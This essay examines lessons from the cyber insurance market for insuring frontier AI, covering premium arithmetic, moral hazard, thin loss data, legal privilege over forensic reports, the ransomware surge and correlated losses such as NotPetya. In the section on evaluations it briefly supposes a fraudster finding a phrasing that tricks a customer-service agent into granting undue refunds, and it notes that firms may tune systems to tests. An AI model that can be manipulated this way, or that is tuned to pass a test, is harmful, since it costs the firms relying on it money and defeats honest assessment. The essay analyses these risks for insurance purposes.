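# What Cyber Insurance Teaches About Insuring Frontier AI

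## How insurance works and why it might make firms safer

Cyber insurance pays for a firm's losses when its computer systems fail or an attacker breaks into them, including the cost of restoring data, income lost while systems are down, ransom payments, and damages owed to people whose information has leaked. Insurers have sold it widely for more than twenty years, and for much of that time officials have hoped it would also push firms to protect themselves better. Insurers are now starting to write policies for losses caused by artificial intelligence, and the same hope has returned.

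The clearest official statement of the idea that insurance could make firms safer dates from October 2012. The US Department of Homeland Security had gathered sixty insurers, risk managers, engineers, academics, infrastructure operators and officials to work out why the cyber insurance market was growing so slowly. In the meeting's report, *Cybersecurity Insurance Workshop* (2012), officials cited a Commerce Department task force that had called cyber insurance a potentially "effective, market-driven way of increasing cybersecurity". Insurers would charge better-protected firms less, and firms would adopt good practice to get the lower price. This was hard to achieve because insurers had too little loss data, many firms wrongly believed that their ordinary policies already covered them, and insurers feared a "cyber hurricane" that would overwhelm them before they had built up reserves. The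 department held three more such meetings by April 2014, according to *Cybersecurity Insurance Reports*, published by its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff describe why people in government and industry looked to insurers rather than regulators to improve cybersecurity. Supporters thought insurers could learn from past claims which security measures worked, reward those measures with discounts, and revise their terms every year, while a government might take many years to pass one rule. In Schwarcz and Wolff's judgement, the market grew but the security gains did not follow.

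The people who now hope insurance will make AI safer often have a financial stake in it. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, takes as its model Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance in Philadelphia, which it credits with rewarding safer building. Two of the three founded a company that insures AI, and the third consults for it. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2025 that insurance "incentivizes behavioral changes, imposes performance standards, and validates operational discipline". *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS that quotes him, takes a similar view of what insurance can do but finds that insurers are mostly backing away from AI. A company needs liability insurance only if it can be held liable, and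 Weil and Arnold (2025), in a submission on the draft report about frontier AI by the Joint California Policy Working Group, argue that insurance probably won't make AI companies bear the cost of the harm they do unless the law first makes them liable for it.

### The arithmetic of a policy

Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 2 percent chance per year of a cyber incident costing $600,000. An insurer offers each firm a policy with a deductible of $100,000, the part of any loss the firm bears itself, and a limit of $500,000, the most the insurer will pay. When an incident happens, the firm pays the first $100,000 and the insurer pays the other $500,000. If the incident cost $3 million, the insurer would still pay $500,000 and the firm would bear the remaining $2.5 million.

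The insurer's expected loss on each policy is the chance of a claim times its size, 0.02 × $500,000, or $10,000. It charges a premium of $14,000. The extra $4,000 pays for staff, brokers and the return on the capital it must hold against bad years. In an average year it collects $14 million and pays twenty claims totaling $10 million, so its loss ratio (claims paid as a share of premiums earned) is about 71 percent.

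If incidents at different firms are independent, the number of claims per year varies around twenty with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4. Claims exceed premiums only when there are more than 28 of them, which happens in roughly one year in thirty. On the same terms, claims would exceed premiums in about one year in three for an insurer with 100 customers, and almost never for one with 10,000. This is because premium income grows in proportion to the number of customers, while the typical variation in claims grows only with the square root of that number. The calculation fails if incidents are linked. A single software flaw that struck all 1,000 firms in the same week would cost the insurer $500 million, about thirty-six years of premiums.

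A firm will pay $14,000 for insurance with $10,000 in expected claims because a small fixed payment spares it a large and uncertain one, as the computer scientist Tyler Moore put it at the 2012 workshop. Big companies could often absorb the loss, but many buy insurance anyway for the insurer's skill in preventing losses and handling claims.

Insurance also changes how much a firm gains from taking care. A security control might cost $4,000 a year and halve the chance of an incident, from 2 percent to 1 percent. An uninsured firm would buy it to avoid $6,000 a year in expected losses. If the firm is insured with a $100,000 deductible, it saves only 1 percent of that deductible, or $1,000, so it does not buy the control. This weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss is called moral hazard. The insurer can restore the incentive with a discount, because the control saves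 it $5,000 a year in expected claims. A $4,500 discount makes the control worth buying again and still leaves the insurer better off. But the insurer has to be able to check that the firm has the control and keeps it switched on.

Another problem, adverse selection, arises before firms buy a policy. Suppose half the firms run a 1 percent risk and half a 3 percent risk, and the insurer cannot tell them apart. A $14,000 policy costs careful firms far more than their expected claims of $5,000, but costs careless firms less than their expected claims of $15,000. The careful firms start to leave, and the insurer expects to lose $1,000 on each careless firm that stays. If it raises the price, it drives away more of the careful firms.

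In 2012, people already disagreed about how much either problem mattered for cyber risk. The Department of Homeland Security listed both among the things that kept insurers out of the market. Moore told the workshop that the bigger obstacle was that so many firms depend on the same few software platforms. For AI, a survey by the Geneva Association (2025), a research body that insurers fund, gives a first hint of adverse selection. It found that firms that use generative AI heavily, or that have already had a serious incident with it, tend to be keener on insurance. This is weak evidence, because heavy users have more to insure, and an insurer can ask about heavy use and charge for it. The past incidents are more worrying, since a firm may be the only party that knows about them.

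### What makes a risk insurable

Insurance researchers commonly test a new risk against nine conditions that Baruch Berliner set out in 1982. The Geneva Association sorts these conditions into three groups.

| Group | Condition | What the insurer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Actuarial | Randomness of losses | Losses that happen by chance and independently of one another |
| Actuarial | Maximum possible loss | A worst case that the insurer could pay |
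| Actuarial | Average loss | Typical claims of moderate size |
| Actuarial | Loss frequency | Enough losses to make a statistical record |
| Actuarial | Information asymmetry | A customer who knows little about its own risk that the insurer cannot find out |
| Market | Adequate premium | A price that covers the insurer's costs and that customers will pay |
| Market | Acceptable limits | Enough cover to be worth buying |
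| Societal | Public policy | Cover that does not reward conduct society wants to stop |
| Societal | Legal permissibility | A law that lets the insurer sell the cover |

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide the list differently in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. They count eight conditions in Berliner and condense them to six, with independence of losses as a separate condition. It probably should be separate for both cyber and AI.

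Cyber risk did poorly on this test. *Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015) used 994 cyber losses from a database of companies' operational losses to assess cyber risk against each of Berliner's conditions. The serious problems were highly interrelated losses, missing data and severe information asymmetry. For generative AI, the Geneva Association points to the size of the largest possible losses, the size of the average loss, and information asymmetry. The problem cyber and AI most clearly share is that the insurer cannot see what the customer is doing. The evidence for AI is weaker, though, because there is no record of losses comparable to the one Biener and colleagues examined.

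Insurers may still cover a risk that does not fully meet one of the conditions for insurability. Most people at the 2012 workshop thought any cyber loss was potentially insurable if someone could put a value on what was lost and someone else would pay a premium to have it restored. By that standard, a plurality considered several losses uninsurable for now, including those from war, critical infrastructure failures, reputational damage, industrial espionage and stolen trade secrets.

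### Insurers as private regulators

In *Outsourcing Regulation*, published within weeks of the workshop, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue (2012) argue that insurers already do much of what safety regulators do, and sometimes do it better, because they have better information and face competition. This contrasts with economists' long-standing view of insurance as a source of carelessness. Ben-Shahar and Logue's main argument is that insurers can profit from reducing risk. Once a customer has paid its premium, the insurer gains from every loss the customer avoids. An insurer that finds cheap ways to cut risk can also require customers to adopt them, lower premiums by more than the measures cost, and take business from its rivals.

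The tools are familiar, and the condensed version of the article for the Cato Institute gives examples of most of them. The first is risk-based pricing, which means charging careful customers less. Unlike a government rule that requires a safety measure, a discount lets each customer decide whether the measure is worth its cost. American car insurers have often taken 20 percent off the premium for drivers who fit a hidden transmitter that helps police recover stolen cars. The transmitters also protect other owners, because thieves can't tell which cars have them. An individual owner has no reason to consider that benefit, but an insurer that covers many car owners does.

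Insurers can also make cover depend on specific controls and carry out inspections. Pollution insurers, for example, send engineers to check how a landfill was built. When checking every applicant would cost too much, an insurer may accept the answers on the application form, investigate only customers who later make a claim, and cancel the policy of anyone who lied.

Refusing cover is an insurer's harshest tool, and its effect depends on how badly the customer needs the policy. CSIS notes that in 2012 the United States and its European allies stopped most of the world's tankers from carrying Iranian crude by cutting off their liability insurance, without which almost no large oil port would let them dock. Few firms need insurance as much as tanker owners do, but many business customers will not deal with a supplier that cannot show proof of it.

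Insurers can influence safety across whole industries through research and lobbying. US car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles, and they lobbied for mandatory airbags. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes still shape American state and city laws. Ben-Shahar and Logue also point to direct evidence from workers' compensation, the compulsory insurance for injuries on the job. Premiums there depend partly on each firm's accident record, and some studies find that this made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms.

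Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two scholars of insurance law, named this claim the "regulation thesis" in 2022 in order to dispute it. They agree that insurers try to reduce moral hazard, but they argue that nearly everything insurers do to control risk only restores some of the care that insurance itself had discouraged. The firm with the $4,500 discount, for example, ends up with exactly the control it would have bought without insurance. To count as a regulator, an insurer would have to reduce losses below what they would have been if nobody had bought insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz think that the obstacles to this are severe and that a growing body of evidence supports their view.

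The fire analogy also has weak points, which Jason Averill, a fire-safety engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, described at the 2012 workshop. Fire is mostly physics, so last year's statistics are a good guide to next year's fires. Only about 7 percent of American fires are arson, and most arsonists are unsophisticated juveniles. Hackers, by contrast, are usually skilled and change their methods when defences change, and one attack can reach millions of computers, whereas a fire destroys one or two buildings. Even if an insurer learned from its claims which defence worked best, attackers might already have adapted to it.

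Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, tries to make this dispute answerable in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). He defines a net regulatory effect as a reduction in harm that occurs when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard their cover creates. The comparison is with a world where liability, markets and self-interest operate without insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz apply the same test. Trout accepts that insurers sometimes fail it, citing some who underpriced risk to win market share and others who taught customers to tick boxes or hide information.

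He also explains when insurers could pass. First, the uninsured firm must be taking the wrong amount of care, since otherwise insurance could not improve matters. The firm may be overconfident, racing a competitor, or judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay the damages it might owe and is therefore less afraid of them. Second, the insurer must be able and willing to correct the mistake.

Suppose a firm's managers think the $4,000 control would cut their risk by a tenth of a percentage point, when it would actually cut it by a full point. They expect it to save them only $600, so they turn it down. Their largest customer then requires them to carry insurance, and the insurer, which knows from its claims how well the control works, offers them a discount of $4,500 a year for adopting it. They accept because the discount is certain, even if they still doubt that the control reduces their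 risk much. In this case losses do fall below the uninsured level, but only because the insurer knows the control's true effect.

### From breach lawsuits to ransomware

Insurers sold some computer cover long before there was much demand for it. Moore told the workshop that one insurer had offered it since the late 1970s and that others joined in the 1990s, when customers made few claims. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers raised prices and began to exclude computer losses from their general policies, which left room for a separate product.

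A California law helped create demand for cyber insurance. In 2002 the state became the first in the United States to make companies report breaches of personal information, partly in response to a theft of state employees' records from one of its own data centres. People who would not otherwise have known that a company had lost their data now found out and sued. Schwarcz and Wolff recount that these class actions were often the largest direct cost of a breach in those years, and insurers began to cover legal fees and settlements. Legal costs were still the largest of three costs reported in a 2015 Ponemon Institute study, which put a breached firm's average at $1.07 million for legal costs, $990,000 for finding and investigating the breach, and $170,000 for notifying people. The notification laws also gave insurers a public record of how often breaches happened, which they lacked for every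 other kind of cyber loss. Moore thought this was why breach cover had succeeded where other kinds had not.

At the time of the 2012 workshop, more than fifty insurers sold cyber policies, but one insurer there estimated that only about a quarter of companies had one. Most of the market was third-party cover, which pays what a firm owes to others. First-party cover, which pays for the firm's own losses, was expensive and rare. It grew with the rise of ransomware, in which criminals lock a firm's files and demand payment to release them. Ransomware harms the victim directly, and policies came to cover the ransom, the interruption to business and a team of specialists to call during an attack. Insurers badly misjudged this risk between 2019 and 2021, and in 2024 ransomware was still the leading cause of cyber claims.

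Buyers worldwide pay very roughly $15 billion a year in cyber insurance premiums, less than industry forecasters once expected by now. Eling, Kartasheva and Ning (2024), in *The supply of cyber risk insurance*, describe the market as small compared with firms' cyber losses and attribute the shortage to insurers rather than buyers. A few cyber losses are enormous, insurers are unsure how likely those are, and customers know more about their own defences than insurers do.

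## Pricing a risk with little loss data

The insurer in the earlier example knew that each customer had a 2 percent chance of an incident. Real cyber insurers had to estimate that chance from past claims, and for years they had very few. A small number of claims is hard to learn from, even when it is good news.

Suppose an insurer has 300 policy-years of experience (300 firms covered for one year, say, or 100 firms for three) and has never paid a claim. If the true chance of a loss were 1 percent a year, the insurer would see no losses in 300 policy-years only about 4.9 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). At 95 percent confidence, it can therefore rule out only loss rates above about 1 percent a year. As a rule of thumb, n policy-years without a loss give an upper limit of about 3/n. With $500,000 claims, a 1 percent loss rate means $5,000 of expected claims per policy each year, while a 0.1 percent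 rate means $500, and the insurer's record is consistent with both. It would need 3,000 policy-years without a loss to lower the limit to 0.1 percent.

This assumes that the risk has not changed. If criminals took up a new method halfway through, only the later 150 policy-years help predict next year's losses, and the ceiling goes back up to 2 percent. Because attackers adapt, a cyber insurer's old records go out of date while it gathers new ones.

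### Why the records stayed thin

Most firms never had to report cyber incidents that fell outside the breach notification laws. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that victims of ransomware or espionage could usually keep quiet, and most did, because publicity could bring lawsuits, regulators and a damaged reputation. A 2022 federal law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to the government. Writing in October 2025, Schwarcz and Wolff expected this duty to start in 2026. They think it could have started twenty years earlier if officials had not relied on insurers to gather the data.

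Insurers built up their own claims records but were slow to share them, because a large private record is an advantage over competitors. By the arithmetic above, ten insurers with 300 clean policy-years each could together rule out loss rates above 0.1 percent, while each alone could rule out only rates above 1 percent. In 2021, after they had already taken the ransomware losses, several large cyber insurers set up CyberAcuView to pool their data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) urges insurers to build a similar shared database for AI incidents. It adds that private AI claims data will quickly lose its commercial value anyway, because the systems change so fast.

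Lawyers kept the most useful information out of the record. When a firm discovers an attack and calls the number on its cyber policy, a law firm often answers. The lawyer then brings in forensic investigators to work out how the attackers got in. This arrangement exists because American law protects communications made to obtain legal advice (attorney-client privilege) and documents prepared for an expected lawsuit (work-product immunity). If the investigators work for the lawyer, people who sue over the breach may be unable to obtain their findings.

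*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines how this affects security, using 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. Many had become more cautious after courts ordered two breached companies, Capital One and the convenience-store chain Rutter's, to hand over their reports. One lawyer estimated that he had obtained written reports in three-quarters of his cases before the Capital One ruling and in at most a quarter afterwards. One investigator said lawyers wanted a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases.

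The reports that do exist are a skewed sample. Several lawyers said they were more willing to have one written when the firm had strong security and was attacked anyway, and less willing when its security was very poor. An insurer who studied only these reports would therefore see many breaches at well-defended firms and might wrongly conclude that defences do little good.

Insurers rarely see even these. They usually get a phone call in which the lawyer answers factual questions. One broker described lawyers who showed slides but would not let anyone photograph them. Insurers accept this partly because they fear losing customers, and partly because they also pay for any lawsuit that follows, so they too would lose money if legal privilege were lost. Some wouldn't know how to use a forensic report. An underwriter whose company lost heavily on ransomware in 2020 told Schwarcz and colleagues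 that it had rebuilt its pricing model "from my understanding and not from real data".

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is. But they spoke to lawyers from 70 percent of the law firms that work with more than two major cyber insurers, so the pattern is probably widespread among insured firms. It can be avoided, though. After a theft of payment card data, the card industry's contracts require an approved investigator to share its findings, and a few insurers had begun to demand reports before paying large claims. Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting incident investigations whether or not a lawyer runs them, and in exchange requiring breached firms to disclose specific forensic evidence.

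### The ransomware surge

The average loss ratio of the twenty largest US cyber insurers rose from 44.6 percent in 2019 to 66.9 percent in 2020, according to data collected by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC, 2021), through which state insurance regulators work together. The highest ratio among them was 114.1 percent, so that insurer's claims exceeded its premiums even before staff costs. Insurers had not anticipated the rise in claims, and the average price of a policy rose by only 0.38 percent in 2020.

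Cyber insurers reacted quickly once they had loss data. Ayers, writing for the insurance data firm Advisen, noted industry reports of price rises between 15 and 50 percent from the last quarter of 2020, and Schwarcz and Wolff say that many customers' premiums doubled or tripled. Insurers also raised deductibles and put lower caps on particular kinds of loss, according to NAIC's *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2024). The higher prices took time to improve results because an insurer earns a premium gradually over the life of the policy. NAIC (2022) found that US insurers sold $4.8 billion of cyber cover in 2021 but earned only $3.6 billion in premiums that year, and that the average loss ratio among the top twenty insurers barely moved.

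The table below takes premiums and policy counts up to 2024 from NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025). The loss ratios come from three sources, so small differences between them mean little. Those for 2019 to 2021 are NAIC's averages for the top twenty insurers, and the range for 2022 and 2023 is from the American Academy of Actuaries. The last two are the rating agency AM Best's figures for the whole industry, as given in *US Cyber-Insurance Premium Growth Slows as Surplus Lines Expand*. The last column is premiums divided by policies, rounded to the nearest $100.

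| Year | Loss ratio | Premiums | Policies in force | Premium per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 44.6% | $2.3 billion | 3.3 million | $700 |
| 2020 | 66.9% | $2.8 billion | 4.0 million | $700 |
| 2021 | 66.4% | $4.8 billion | 3.7 million | $1,300 |
| 2022 | 40–50% | $7.3 billion | 3.9 million | $1,900 |
| 2023 | 40–50% | $7.2 billion | 4.4 million | $1,700 |
| 2024 | 48.7% | $7.1 billion | 4.4 million | $1,600 |
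| 2025 | 53.0% | $7.5 billion | not available | not available |

The average premium is low because more than half of these policies are small add-ons to other insurance, so it is only a rough guide to what a firm with a full cyber policy pays.

Prices have since fallen for eight quarters in a row, through the first quarter of 2026, and the 2025 loss ratio was the first above 50 percent since the surge, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). Most of the apparent growth in premiums in 2025 came from one insurer, Beazley, which moved business from an offshore company to an American one. The rating agency Fitch, which counts differently, puts the growth at nearly 11 percent, as reported in Asia Insurance Post's *U.S. cyber insurance market bounces back, raises underwriting risk* (2026). Third-party claims are also rising, and because lawsuits take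 years to settle, the 2025 loss ratio could end up higher than it now looks.

### Why insurers missed it

Schwarcz and Wolff blame poor data. Insurers had relied on past trends, and ransomware criminals departed from them. This explains well why insurers were surprised, but it explains less well why loss ratios came down after 2021, when lawyers had, if anything, become less willing to put findings in writing. Better forensic reports on the 2017 breaches would not have shown insurers how many gangs would demand ransoms in 2020. Pooled claims data might have shown the rise sooner, and insurers might then have raised prices in 2020 instead of 2021.

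The pandemic probably worsened a surge that had already begun. Trout points to the pandemic as a cause, and the trade article *Cyber Insurance Market Hardens* blames working from home. The article notes that complaints of cybercrime to the FBI rose from about 250,000 a year before 2019 to more than 750,000 in 2020 and 2021, but those complaints include a great deal of fraud against individuals, which cyber insurers don't cover. Schwarcz and Wolff date the start of the surge to 2019. *Cyber Insurance Market Hardens* projects a loss ratio of 129 percent for cyber policies sold that year at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, compared with 37 percent for those sold in 2015. Some of the 2019 policies ran into the first months of the pandemic, which could have added to their losses. Ransomware also remained common after the pandemic, when cyber insurance was comfortably profitable. The 2025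 NAIC report cites a study that found it in 44 percent of data breaches.

Trout and colleagues attribute the trouble to insurers not having agreed on the minimum security controls a customer should have. An insurer that insisted on strict controls could lose customers to one that didn't. Their explanation is plausible, since brokers and customers pressed insurers to keep their checks light. For AI, they conclude that reinsurers should encourage insurers to recognise certain standards, possibly as a condition of cover.

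This explanation is hard to test because insurers changed their prices, terms and demands at about the same time, but the NAIC figures allow a rough check. Multiplying the loss ratio by the premium per policy gives claims of about $460 per policy in 2020 and $790 in 2024. Over the same years the premium per policy rose faster, from $685 to about $1,620. Customers who bought more cover would have pushed up both figures, and claims might have risen more without the stricter controls. Even so, higher prices seem to account for most of the fall in the loss ratio.

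### Pricing the portfolio and pricing the firm

An insurer can correct the price of its whole portfolio without knowing why claims have risen. In the example of 1,000 firms paying $14,000 each, suppose the number of claims doubles from twenty to forty. Claims come to $20 million against premiums of $14 million, a loss ratio of 143 percent. If the insurer doubles the price to $28,000 at the next renewal and keeps its customers, the ratio returns to 71 percent. The insurer needs to know only its total claims, and since cyber policies usually last one year, it can adjust the price every year. American cyber insurers did roughly this in 2021 and 2022, though they were late by a year or so. The market as a whole stayed profitable, but individual insurers' results varied far more than the market's. Among the twenty largest in 2024, loss ratios ran from 9 to 96 percent.

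Doubling everyone's price doesn't reward careful firms. To do that, the insurer has to know how much a given control reduces the chance of a loss, which takes more data. Suppose it wants to confirm that the $4,000 control from the earlier example cuts the chance of an incident from 2 percent to 1 percent. By a standard calculation, it needs about 2,300 policy-years from firms with the control and another 2,300 from firms without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It also needs to know which firms had the control switched on when they were attacked, a detail that lawyers prefer not to put in writing.

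With little loss data, insurers mostly priced cyber risk on what they could observe. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, by Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, examined the policies and rate schedules that insurers file with state regulators. Its abstract, reprinted in Bruce Schneier's *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies* (2017), describes surprising variation in how insurers set premiums. Many charged a flat rate based on expected loss. Others adjusted that rate for the firm's revenue or assets, its industry, and its chosen limit and deductible. Only the more sophisticated schedules also accounted for the firm's security controls.

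Revenue is a sensible basis for pricing, because a bigger firm has more income to lose and usually more records to steal. But it is a much better guide to the size of a loss than to how well the firm prevents one. Two manufacturers with the same revenue would pay about the same premium even if only one had tested its backups. Schwarcz and Wolff say that most premiums still depend on revenue or sector, and that firms therefore have little financial reason to invest in security.

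The rate schedules are several years old, and insurers may have improved since. The 2025 NAIC report says underwriters look favourably on firms that invest in controls. The study would be hard to repeat, though, because about 60 percent of American cyber premiums now go to surplus lines insurers, which generally do not have to file their rates.

There are also hints of adverse selection, which uniform pricing encourages. The number of policies fell by 6.8 percent in 2021, when prices rose fastest. NAIC's figures do not show whether the firms that left were careful ones put off by the price or risky ones that insurers had turned away. Fred Eslami of AM Best says that for several years large companies with sophisticated defences have been moving some or all of their cyber risk to captives, which are insurers that they own. If he is right, some of the best risks have left both the market and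 the NAIC figures.

### Loss records for AI

Insurers have even less loss data for AI. As with most cyber incidents, no law requires firms to report most AI failures, and many leave no visible trace. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for accidents such as self-driving car crashes, which are hard to hide and may be frequent enough to support good predictions. They are more pessimistic about predicting losses from chatbots that give customers wrong advice and agents (AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision) that send money to the wrong place. Sometimes nobody will know that AI was involved. If a criminal uses a model to find a software flaw and write code to exploit it, the victim's insurer will record an ordinary cyber claim. Insurers probably pay most AI losses today under older policies that never mention AI, and they may not label those claims as AI losses either.

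Trout and colleagues want governments to require disclosure of severe AI incidents and to run a voluntary, anonymous database for the rest, modelled on NASA's for aviation. They also want insurers to encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. The privilege problem would probably defeat this last proposal in its simple form, because any firm that expects a lawsuit, not just one that has been hacked, has reason to avoid a written account of what it did wrong. A policy requirement would work better if the law also protected the report, as Schwarcz and colleagues propose for cyber incidents.

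AI risk may also change faster than cyber risk did. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own is doubling roughly every four months. At that pace, agents in use at the end of a one-year policy could handle tasks eight times as long as those the underwriter considered at the start. That doesn't make them eight times as likely to cause a loss. Trout and colleagues report that accuracy has been improving, though reliability has improved more slowly than capability. They worry that the worst losses are becoming more severe. The typical alarming case in 2022 was a chatbot that invented a refund policy, and by 2025 families were suing over deaths.

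Other people's AI can also change a firm's risk. In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Annual cyber policies sold that January still had nine months to run.

Schwarcz and Wolff point to one way AI could be easier to insure than cyber risk. Cyber incidents almost always involve an attacker who adapts, while many AI failures are plain mistakes. An insurer can count the mistakes that a particular system makes at a steady rate, at least until the developer updates the system.

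### Test scores in place of claims

Trout and colleagues propose making up for the lack of claims by pricing from evaluations, which they call "quasi-actuarial data". In an evaluation, testers give a system a set of tasks under controlled conditions and score each result. They can run thousands of trials before the system has caused any loss and repeat them for each new version, which directly addresses the problem of claims data going out of date. Trout and colleagues would combine the scores with information about the system's design and safeguards, and would have insurers require regular testing, including red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave. Many of the proposal's authors work for companies that would benefit from it, including an AI insurer, brokers and AI developers.

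An evaluation measures how often a system fails on the tasks that the testers chose. An insurer needs to know how much it will pay out in a year, and several other quantities lie in between:

expected claims per year = uses per year × failures per use × share of failures that cause an insured loss × average size of the loss

Suppose a retailer's customer-service agent handles 200,000 conversations a year, and testers found no serious errors in 3,000 sample conversations. By the same rule of thumb as before, they can rule out a serious error rate above about 0.1 percent, which still allows up to 200 serious errors a year. If one error in a hundred leads to a $5,000 claim, the insurer should expect to pay up to $10,000 a year, or up to $1,000 if one in a thousand does. The evaluation doesn't measure how often errors lead to claims. That depends on whether staff catch the errors, what customers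 do about them, and how courts treat the resulting complaints.

Even the error rate measured in testing may not hold in real use. Customers ask things that testers didn't think of, and some of them will try to trick the system. If one phrasing in ten thousand makes an agent grant refunds it shouldn't, a random test will probably miss it, but a fraudster who finds it can use it repeatedly. If the test score determines the premium, the firm and its suppliers also have a reason to tune the system to the test.

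An insurer needs claims data to learn how much a better score reduces losses. Finding out whether high-scoring agents cause half as many losses as low-scoring ones would take thousands of policy-years, during which developers will have replaced the agents several times. A score might still rank systems correctly, which would be an improvement on revenue and sector. An insurer could give the better-scoring agent a modest discount and correct its overall price level each year, as cyber insurers do. Scores track losses most closely in performance policies, which pay when a system falls short of a stated standard, because the insured event is close to what the test measures.

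Cyber insurers already have something like AI evaluations in security assessments and penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a firm's systems. Courts rarely treat these as privileged, and several lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues that they had assessments toned down before clients saw them. One told the testers to leave a damning report as a draft. Most interviewees still thought that fear of creating evidence did not deter many firms from testing. An AI insurer could commission the evaluation itself so that the customer's lawyer does not edit it, but the customer would then have a written warning on file about any reported fault it left unfixed.

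When an insurer covers a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models, evaluations are least informative about the losses that worry people most. A test can show that a model refused all 3,000 requests to explain how to make a pathogen. Turning that result into a yearly probability of an epidemic requires assumptions about who would ask, how hard they would try, and whether they could carry out the instructions. No claims record exists to check those assumptions. Nuclear insurers also had to price accidents that had hardly ever happened. An AI insurer also could not count on correcting its price the following year, as cyber insurers did after 2020, because the first claim might use up all its capital.

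## Losses that hit many policyholders at once

An insurer that corrects its prices once a year, as cyber insurers did after 2020, must first survive the year in which it learns they were too low. Its survival depends largely on how many of its customers suffer losses at the same time, which insurers call accumulation risk. The earlier example left this risk out by assuming that incidents at the 1,000 firms were independent, and even a slight correlation between them greatly changes the result.

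### What a small correlation does

Let σ be the standard deviation of one year's claims on a single policy. Let ρ be the correlation between the claims on any two policies, which is 0 if a claim by one firm tells the insurer nothing about the other and 1 if the two always claim together. The variance of total claims on n policies is the sum of n terms of σ², one for each policy, and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing the total by n divides the variance by n², so the standard deviation of the average claim per policy is

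σ√((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n)

If ρ is zero, this becomes σ/√n, which approaches zero as the insurer sells more policies. If ρ is above zero, it never falls below σ√ρ, however many policies the insurer sells.

With a 2 percent chance of a $500,000 claim, the standard deviation of a policy's annual claims, σ, is $70,000. For an insurer with 10,000 independent customers, the average claim per policy varies by about $700 from year to year, against a margin of $4,000 between the premium and expected claims. If the correlation between customers' claims is 0.01, the average varies by about $7,000. Most statisticians would struggle to detect a correlation that small, but it makes the insurer's results ten times as volatile. Growing to a million customers would barely help, because the variation can't fall below σ√ρ, which is also $7,000.

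The correlation is exactly 0.01 if, for example, 1.8 percent of firms have an incident in 49 years out of 50, and a shared cause raises this to 11.8 percent in the fiftieth. The long-run average is still 2 percent. The insurer with 10,000 customers collects $140 million a year. In an ordinary year it pays about 180 claims, or $90 million. In the bad year it pays 1,180 claims, or $590 million, which is $450 million more than it collects in premiums. With 100,000 customers, the shortfall would be $4.5 billion.

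The insurer has to keep that $450 million available every year because nobody knows which year will be the bad one. If investors want a 10 percent annual return for putting it at risk, the capital costs $4,500 per policy, more than the whole $4,000 margin. Premiums would have to rise by up to a third, although expected claims are still $10,000. Trout and colleagues add that when a single loss can dwarf everything else an insurer covers, each new policy may add more catastrophic risk than its premium can cover, in which case diversification doesn't work at all.

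The example also shows why insurers like exclusions. The extra claims in the bad year make up only a tenth of expected claims, or $1,000 per policy per year, but they account for nearly all of the capital the insurer needs. Excluding the shared cause removes cover worth $1,000 a year to the average customer and saves the insurer $4,500.

### From WannaCry to the Microsoft outage

In May 2017 the WannaCry worm, ransomware that spread between Windows computers through a flaw in the operating system, reached more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations, including British hospitals, had not installed it. The risk modeller Cyence put the total cost at about $4 billion, while others guessed a few hundred million. Trout gives the insured loss as $60 million. A security researcher found the worm's off switch within a day.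 Many of the victims probably had no cyber policy.

The NotPetya attack came the following month. The attackers broke into the company behind a Ukrainian accounting program and hid their malware in a routine update, so it reached every firm that used the program to file Ukrainian taxes. Within a firm's network, it spread through the same Windows flaw as WannaCry. It also collected passwords from the memory of each infected computer and used them to log in to others, so one unpatched machine could infect a whole network of patched ones. It displayed a ransom note, but victims who paid could not get their data back. Within hours, the malware spread from multinational companies' Ukrainian offices to the rest of their networks. Carnegie Endowment (2020), a Washington think tank, attributes the attack to the Russian government and puts the losses at about $10 billion, across hundreds of organisations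 in dozens of countries.

Artemis' *Merck & silent cyber impacts drove Petya industry loss* reports that insurers' share of the Petya losses was just under $3.3 billion, according to Property Claim Services, a firm that tallies insured losses. About 90 percent of this came under silent cover, meaning older policies that neither named nor excluded cyber attacks. The drug company Merck accounted for roughly $2 billion of the total. Its cyber policy paid $250 million, and the other $1.75 billion fell on insurers that had not intended to cover malware.

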